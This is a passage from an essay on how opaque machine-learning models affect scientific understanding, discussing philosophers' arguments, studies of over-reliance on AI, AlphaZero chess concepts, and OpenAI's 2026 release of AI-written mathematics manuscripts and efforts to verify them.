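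Intellectual debt differs from *technical debt*, the name programmers give to the later work created by hasty changes to software. In 2012 a routine update at the Royal Bank of Scotland left millions of customers unable to use their accounts normally, which Zittrain traces to years of accumulated complexity. Technical debt usually belongs to one organisation, which can remove it by rebuilding its software, even if that is expensive. Intellectual debt can build up between systems that belong to different people, none of whom is responsible for the combination. Rewriting the code doesn't remove intellectual debt, because someone has to discover an explanation that nobody yet has.

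Finally, Zittrain fears that research will move from explanation towards prediction. Companies hold much of the data, and many are content with answers that work, so unexplained answers may accumulate unseen by the academics who would want to explain them. He proposes a public record of where people rely on such answers, with copies of important data and algorithms held in trust, so that researchers can decide which answers most urgently need explaining.

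### Whether an explanation is necessary

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London responded to demands for explanation in medicine. He pointed out that doctors have long prescribed treatments such as aspirin and lithium without knowing how they work, because experience and trials showed that they worked. He also thinks medical theories are often too incomplete or mistaken to guide treatment safely, so patients benefit more from careful testing than from a plausible explanation.

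The history of heart drugs supports him. In a trial published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. Doctors had good reason to expect these drugs to save lives, because the drugs suppress irregular heartbeats, and people who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly.

London's argument works best when the test conditions resemble those of actual use. A drug trial assigns the treatment to patients at random, so it measures the treatment's effect, which the pneumonia records couldn't show. A proper trial of the neural network might have exposed the asthma rule, though patients might have died as a result. A test result also goes out of date if the conditions change. Human bodies respond to aspirin much as they did a century ago, whereas Google reported 86 changes to its search engine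 in June and July 2012.

Researchers can also explain some of a model's answers quickly. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at MIT trained a network on 2,335 molecules that they had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*, then used it to search a library of about 6,000 others. It identified halicin, a substance once studied as a diabetes treatment. Halicin killed many kinds of bacteria, including some that resist most antibiotics. The same paper reported evidence that halicin works by disrupting the difference in acidity across bacteria's inner membrane, which they use as a source of energy.

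A learned model suggested how enterololin, an antibiotic announced in 2025, might work. Stokes's group, by then at McMaster University in Canada, found the drug in a laboratory screen. A model called DiffDock then predicted that it attaches to LolCDE, a group of proteins that helps bacteria build their outer layer. Nobody could fully explain the prediction, but it gave the researchers a target to test. They grew bacteria that could survive the drug and found mutations in the genes for those proteins, which supported the prediction.

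These examples weaken the fear that learned predictions will discourage people from seeking explanations, but the explanations cover only the results, not how the models reached them. Biologists now know roughly how halicin kills bacteria. That doesn't tell them how the network identified it, so they can't say which useful molecules the network would miss. This hardly matters in drug discovery, because chemists test every candidate in the laboratory anyway, but it matters more when the prediction itself determines what happens to someone.

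In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones instead. She says a separate explanation can't match an opaque model in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the model. One of her examples is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its formula is secret and may use more than 130 facts about a person. On data from Florida, a three-part rule did about as well. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

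Rudin also reasons that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable. Breiman had used the same fact to argue against trusting any one readable model as a description of nature. These conclusions are compatible, since a court can check a readable rule for mistakes without believing that it describes the causes of crime.

Caruana and colleagues' results support her view on accuracy. The researchers compared models on the pneumonia records and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

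| Model | AUC for pneumonia deaths | AUC for return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Readable curves and pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The readable model was the best on one task and nearly matched the best on the other. But both tasks used tables whose columns already had medical meanings, such as age or heart rate. A photograph of a mole has only pixels, and a graph of the risk for each pixel would not help a doctor. Rudin and others have also built more readable models for images, but there is less evidence that they can match opaque ones.

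Larger models are also harder to read. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a doctor could go through in an afternoon, but the hospital readmission model has 4,456. Caruana and colleagues showed the six most important terms for each of three patients. These made good medical sense, but nobody is likely to check the rest for another rule like the one about asthma.

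## What opaque models do to scientific understanding

Before deep learning became common, philosophers already had a name for the problem of a model too big to check. In 2009 Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process *epistemically opaque* to someone who doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to trust its result. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. Anyone patient enough could repeat the arithmetic in Richardson's weather forecast, as Peter Lynch did, but nobody can follow a modern weather simulation step by step.

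A trained network is opaque partly for the same reason. The one that learned to predict orbits has 109 million parameters and needs roughly one multiplication for each of them to make a prediction. Checking one multiplication a second, nonstop, would take about three and a half years. A meteorologist can't check every step of a simulation either, but still knows what each step is for, because people wrote the equations. As *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out, people understand the training of a network well enough that students often write the code for it in their first course. They don't understand the trained network as well. Philosophers disagree about how much this opacity prevents scientists from understanding the world.

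### Evidence from outside the model

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that scientists can learn about the world from a model without knowing exactly how it works, as long as they have evidence that connects it to the world. She calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*.

She begins with a simple model from 1971, in which Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. After enough moves the board was segregated, even though a coin could stay where it was with only 30% of its neighbours of its own kind. The result is the same with coins or a computer, so the details of the implementation can stay hidden. On its own, the model showed only how segregation could arise from personal preferences. It didn't help to explain any real city until about 20 years later,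 when there was some evidence that such preferences do affect where people move.

Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. One of them, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict which of 78 conditions a patient would develop, and it did so more accurately than earlier methods. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, though, and its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a record of the test does little to identify who is ill. The network's predictions apparently depended on doctors' decisions as well as on disease. Sullivan thinks Deep Patient shows that past records can be used to predict illness, but does not yet explain why people fall ill.

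The second network sorts photographs of moles. Doctors have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so Sullivan thinks this network can help people understand why a mole needs a biopsy. The third predicts from photographs on dating sites whether someone is gay. With five photographs of each person, it picked out the gay man from a pair of men 91% of the time and the lesbian from a pair of women 83% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But the network could also use grooming and poses, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth. Sullivan thinks this network explains nothing about the origins of sexual orientation, however accurate it is.

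The comparison shows that equally opaque models can differ in what scientists learn from them, but the mole example is weaker than she suggests. In 2018 some of the researchers behind that network reported that it seemed more likely to classify a mole as cancerous if the photograph included a ruler. Dermatologists tend to measure the moles that worry them, so rulers are correlated with cancer in the training data. Decades of research on moles can't support a prediction that depends on a ruler. To find out whether the research applies, someone has to learn what the network responds to, which means making it less opaque.

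Sullivan partly accepts this. She says that knowing only a model's inputs and outputs wouldn't be enough, and she suggests using saliency maps to catch shortcuts of this kind. But saliency maps can be unreliable. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* (2022), she adds that the more harm a wrong conclusion could do, the more transparent a model's inferences need to be.

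### Checking an idea without trusting its source

Duede (2022) thinks philosophers are more pessimistic than scientists about opaque models because philosophers haven't looked at how scientists use them. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which someone has an idea, and the context of justification, in which someone shows that it is right. If scientists can check an idea by other means, it doesn't matter that it came from an opaque network.

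One of his cases comes from knot theory, where a knot is a closed loop in space. Some of the numbers that describe a knot come from algebra, including a whole number called the signature, σ. Others, such as volume, come from the geometry of the space around the knot. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with mathematicians to find out whether the two kinds of number were related.

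1. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric numbers. It did much better than chance, which suggested that a relationship existed.
2. They measured how strongly each input affected the prediction, and three of them mattered far more than the rest.
3. The mathematicians combined these three into a new quantity, the slope. They guessed that the slope is roughly twice the signature, with |2σ − slope| < c₁vol + c₂, where vol is the volume and c₁ and c₂ are constants.
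4. The guess agreed with several large data sets, but the mathematicians then constructed knots that broke it.
5. They brought in another geometric quantity, the injectivity radius (inj), and proved that |2σ − slope| ≤ c·vol/inj³ for some constant c.

Nothing in the proof depends on the network, so the network's opacity can't make the theorem doubtful. The fourth step matters as much as the fifth, because it shows that the mathematicians could detect a wrong suggestion even when a lot of data supported it.

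Duede's other case turned out less well. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network with 13,451 parameters to predict where aftershocks follow large earthquakes. It did much better than the usual measure of stress in the ground, and its predictions closely matched certain other measures of stress, which gave geophysicists something new to investigate. A year later, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's accuracy with a formula that had two fitted parameters. They did slightly better using only the distance from the earthquake and how far the fault had slipped, without any measure of stress. The network may therefore have suggested a physical cause when distance was enough to predict the aftershocks. The case shows that a plausible suggestion can gain influence before anyone checks it, though it doesn't refute Duede, since other scientists did check this one.

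Many predictions never get an independent check. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022), Duede asks what entitles scientists to accept a network's output as a claim in its own right. He thinks they can be entitled to, but not by a good record on test cases alone. Networks that do equally well on a test may behave quite differently in use, and the test may contain too few of the rare cases that matter. If a dangerous kind of case turns up once in 10,000, a test of 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of including none. Scientists also rely on mercury thermometers without checking every reading, but they know the physical process that makes a thermometer work, whereas they have no comparable knowledge of the network.

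### How a network works and what it has learned

Boge objects that Sullivan's account doesn't go far enough. He distinguishes knowing how a network learns and computes its answers from knowing what it has learned about the data. Scientists can often do without the first, but he thinks they need the second to understand the world.

Work in particle physics suggests that a model can learn the equivalent of a physical formula without being given it. When a particle decays before it reaches the detector, physicists calculate its mass from the particles it leaves behind. If there are two of these, with energies E₁ and E₂ and momenta p₁ and p₂, the original particle's mass M is given by M² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|², in units where the speed of light is 1. For example, if two photons each have an energy of 62.5 and move in opposite directions, their momenta cancel and the original particle's mass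 was 125. In 2014 Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained several kinds of model to recognise new particles in simulated collisions. Most did much worse unless physicists supplied calculated quantities such as this mass. A deep network did almost as well without them, apparently because it had learned something equivalent from the more basic measurements.

Four years later, Spencer Chang and colleagues found a way to test what such a network had learned. They reweighted the simulated collisions so that a chosen quantity no longer helped to distinguish those with a new particle from those without, and measured how much worse the network did. For one hypothetical particle, the network did no better than guessing once they removed information about mass. For another, they had to remove both the mass and a quantity that describes the directions in which the resulting particles fly off. They could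 thus identify what the network was using without examining its weights.

However, they could do this only because they already had names for the quantities. Boge worries that a network could pick out a group of unusual collisions without any labels or theory to guide it, and that explaining them would take a concept nobody has yet. When physicists found the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, no theory required it, and Isidor Rabi asked who had ordered it. But they could measure its mass and charge, so they could at least say what they had found. With the network's collisions, they might not know what the members of the group had in common. This is still only a possibility, although the probes that found forces in an orbit-predicting network had the same limitation.

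The ruler is a simpler example of Boge's point. Evidence about moles is useful only if the network responds to moles, so scientists sometimes have to find out what the network has learned before they can reduce link uncertainty.

### Understanding as a skill

These arguments are mostly about understanding why something happens. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025), separates this explanatory understanding from two other kinds. Someone has objectual understanding of a subject if they grasp how its parts depend on one another, as a climate scientist does with carbon dioxide and temperature. Pragmatic understanding is the skill to work with something successfully to reach a goal, and it has to come from practice. Seeing a tumour in an X-ray, for example, takes training as well as good eyesight. Stuart argues that explanatory and objectual understanding often require pragmatic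 understanding, because people who can't use an explanation haven't really grasped it.

On this view, a network has no understanding because it isn't responsible for its abilities, but scientists who learn to use it well do gain some. Stuart says any laboratory that uses AlphaFold has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding. This seems too generous, because the laboratory has become good at getting shapes from AlphaFold, which doesn't show how a chain folds. Stuart does say the skill is mainly an understanding of the tool and only indirectly of what the tool is for. Scientists probably come closer to understanding proteins when they also know where the tool fails, as when AlphaFold kept placing ATP in a pocket that was no longer there.

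The same account implies that a successful tool can reduce understanding if people stop practising. A 2025 study looked at doctors in four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to find bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed as well. But it measured the skill directly, and few arguments about understanding are based on such measurements.

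These philosophers would disagree about what a hospital loses when it adopts the network that sorts moles. Sullivan sees a loss if nobody has evidence that the features the network responds to are connected with cancer. Boge would also see a loss if the network had found a real sign of cancer that doctors can't identify. Stuart would see one if dermatologists stopped learning to recognise melanomas themselves, even if every patient got the right answer. Duede would see no harm as long as something else checks the answers, but that condition is hard to meet. A biopsy can check the network when it classifies a mole as dangerous, but a patient whose mole it classifies as harmless usually goes home, and nobody learns of a mistake until the cancer grows.

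### Illusions of understanding

All of these losses assume that people would notice them. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that scientists may come to understand less while believing that they understand more. They reviewed how researchers hoped to use AI, for instance to read the literature, stand in for human participants in experiments, analyse data or review papers, and described three illusions that could follow:

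- Scientists may mistake a model's ability to predict something for their own understanding of it.
- They may believe that they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test.
- They may think that AI has no point of view, when it reflects its data and its developers.

The first of these extends a finding from psychology. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday objects such as zips, then to explain in detail how the objects work. After trying, people gave themselves lower ratings. Messeri and Crockett argue from results like this one, and their article includes no measurements of scientists who use AI.

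The closest tests since then have involved other people. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand school students in Turkey access to a chatbot while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary version solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than those without a chatbot, but scored 17% lower than them on a later exam taken without it. They didn't realise that they had learned less. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than people in an earlier study who had worked without it, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

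These experiments support the idea that help from AI can make people overconfident. Scientists might not make the same mistake, because they have more training than the students and more reason to check. Researchers could test this by repeating Rozenblit and Keil's experiment with biologists who use AlphaFold, asking them to rate their understanding of how a protein folds before and after they try to explain it.

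### More papers on fewer topics

Messeri and Crockett's second illusion is easier to study, because papers record which topics scientists choose. Qianyue Hao and colleagues published the largest study of this kind in *Nature* in 2026. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI, from early machine learning to recent chatbots. When checked against experts' labels, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed papers and false alarms.

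| Comparison | Difference associated with AI |
|---|---|
| Papers published by each scientist | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations received by each scientist | 4.84 times as many |
| Time until a scientist leads a project | 1.37 years less |
| Range of topics covered by the papers | 4.63% smaller |
| Engagement between scientists | 22% lower |

The range of topics is measured by how widely a sample of papers spreads out on a kind of map, where papers with similar content are close together. Engagement is measured by how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite one another. The results suggest that more scientists are working on the same popular problems without building on each other's answers.

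The figures for individual scientists are the most striking but the hardest to interpret, because the scientists chose for themselves whether to use AI. Suppose 200 scientists in well-funded laboratories publish six papers a year each and 800 others publish two. If half of the first group use AI but only 5% of the second, AI users will publish an average of 4.9 papers a year and the rest 2.5, even if AI has no effect. Ambition, skill and choice of field could produce similar differences. The narrowing may also have other causes, since AI works best on topics with plenty of data, and those topics may attract many scientists anyway.

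Even so, argument and measurement agree better here than anywhere else in this debate. Messeri and Crockett expected scientists to concentrate on questions that suit AI, and Hao and colleagues found a small narrowing of that kind. But their study doesn't show that anyone holds the illusion, because scientists may know that their field has narrowed. It also can't show that scientists understand their topics less, since a field could cover fewer topics but explain them better.

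In a 2023 *Nature* survey of more than 1,600 researchers, the most common concern about AI tools, reported by 69%, was that they could lead to more reliance on recognising patterns without understanding them. *Nature* had emailed more than 40,000 scientists, so those who replied may have had unusually strong views. A 2025 survey of 2,430 researchers by the publisher Wiley found that the share using AI had risen from 57% to 84% in a year, while the share worried about invented answers had risen from 51% to 64%. Scientists evidently don't have to trust these tools to use them. Neither survey tested researchers' understanding.

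### Learning chess from AlphaZero

People can also learn from an opaque network. In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for chess ideas that human players didn't already have.

1. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguish the positions AlphaZero aims for from those it considers and rejects. Each such pattern is a candidate for a concept.
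2. They tested whether a candidate was teachable by training another network on a few example positions and checking whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves in new ones.
3. They removed candidates that human games could account for.
4. They gave four grandmasters puzzles based on the remaining concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, then gave them new puzzles based on the same concepts.

All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first, with gains of about 6 to 42 percentage points. Each stage had only a dozen or so puzzles, so the smallest gain amounts to about one extra puzzle. The experiment had no comparison group that studied ordinary solutions, so practice or easier puzzles could account for some of the improvement. The results are promising, but four people are too few to show how well the method works in general.

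The grandmasters learned from examples without being given a stated rule, much as the network had learned from games. In Stuart's terms, they gained some pragmatic understanding. The researchers had to find out what AlphaZero had learned before they could teach it to the grandmasters, which supports Boge, but they didn't need a name for each concept in advance. This is one way around the difficulty with unfamiliar collisions, though it was easier in chess because AlphaZero can supply an answer to any position, whereas a particle physicist can't use a network to check whether a new explanation is correct.

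### Proofs and the reasons behind them

Mathematicians can be certain that something is true and still feel that they don't understand it. For example, one can prove that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2 by checking it for n = 1 and then showing that, if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The second step works because n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2. This proves the formula but doesn't show where it came from. A second proof pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. The numbers from 1 to 10 form five pairs that each add up to 11, for a total of 55. Anyone who has seen this proof can use the same method to add 5, 8, 11 and 14, which form two pairs of 19.

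The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that his colleagues want this sort of understanding as well as the knowledge that a theorem is true. His example was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked a very large number of cases. Many mathematicians were dissatisfied. Thurston thought they wanted a proof that people could understand, and that their dissatisfaction had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth.

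That problem may soon be far more common. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service for individual users. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open conjecture about how hard it is to solve certain problems even approximately. Another claimed result would rule out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in a region where nobody had been able to before.

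Mathematicians had hardly begun to check the manuscripts a day later. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release confirmed the results. But International Business Times Australia says the group hasn't endorsed them, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says nobody has verified them independently. It would be safer to treat the results as claims for now.

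Computers can do some of the checking. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This check doesn't establish whether a result is new or important, and a person still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the one in the manuscript. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and it revised 14 others. Those 17 are about 2% of the total, but that share is a poor guide to how many errors remain, because so few people had had time to look for them.

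The release is a good test of Duede's argument. If a Lean proof passes and its statement is right, the theorem is true, however opaque the model that produced it. People can inspect the rules the checking program follows, so they can trust it without having to trust the network. For results without a formal version, mathematicians have to find the errors themselves, and the first day's corrections show that there were some. The evidence here supports Duede's argument that independent checking can make up for opacity, as long as the checking is done.

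How the model found the proofs is also in doubt. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every manuscript came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. Engadget reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the magazine that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, and it released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups. Without the prompts, it is harder to learn how anyone might have thought of a proof, though the proof is no less valid.

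Formal checking can sometimes lead people to understand a proof. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking one of his own difficult proofs in Lean, because he wasn't completely sure of it. Volunteers confirmed the hardest part within about six months. Scholze said the work also taught him what made the proof succeed, because the volunteers had to take it apart and restate each piece. He might have learned much less if a machine had only reported that the proof was correct. The advisory group had asked AI companies to publish mathematical results promptly and not to turn them into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI has also promised to pay for workshops and conferences where mathematicians can try to understand the major results, The Free Press Journal reports. OpenAI's model takes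 three hours of computation per proof, so it can produce proofs much faster than people can hold workshops about them.
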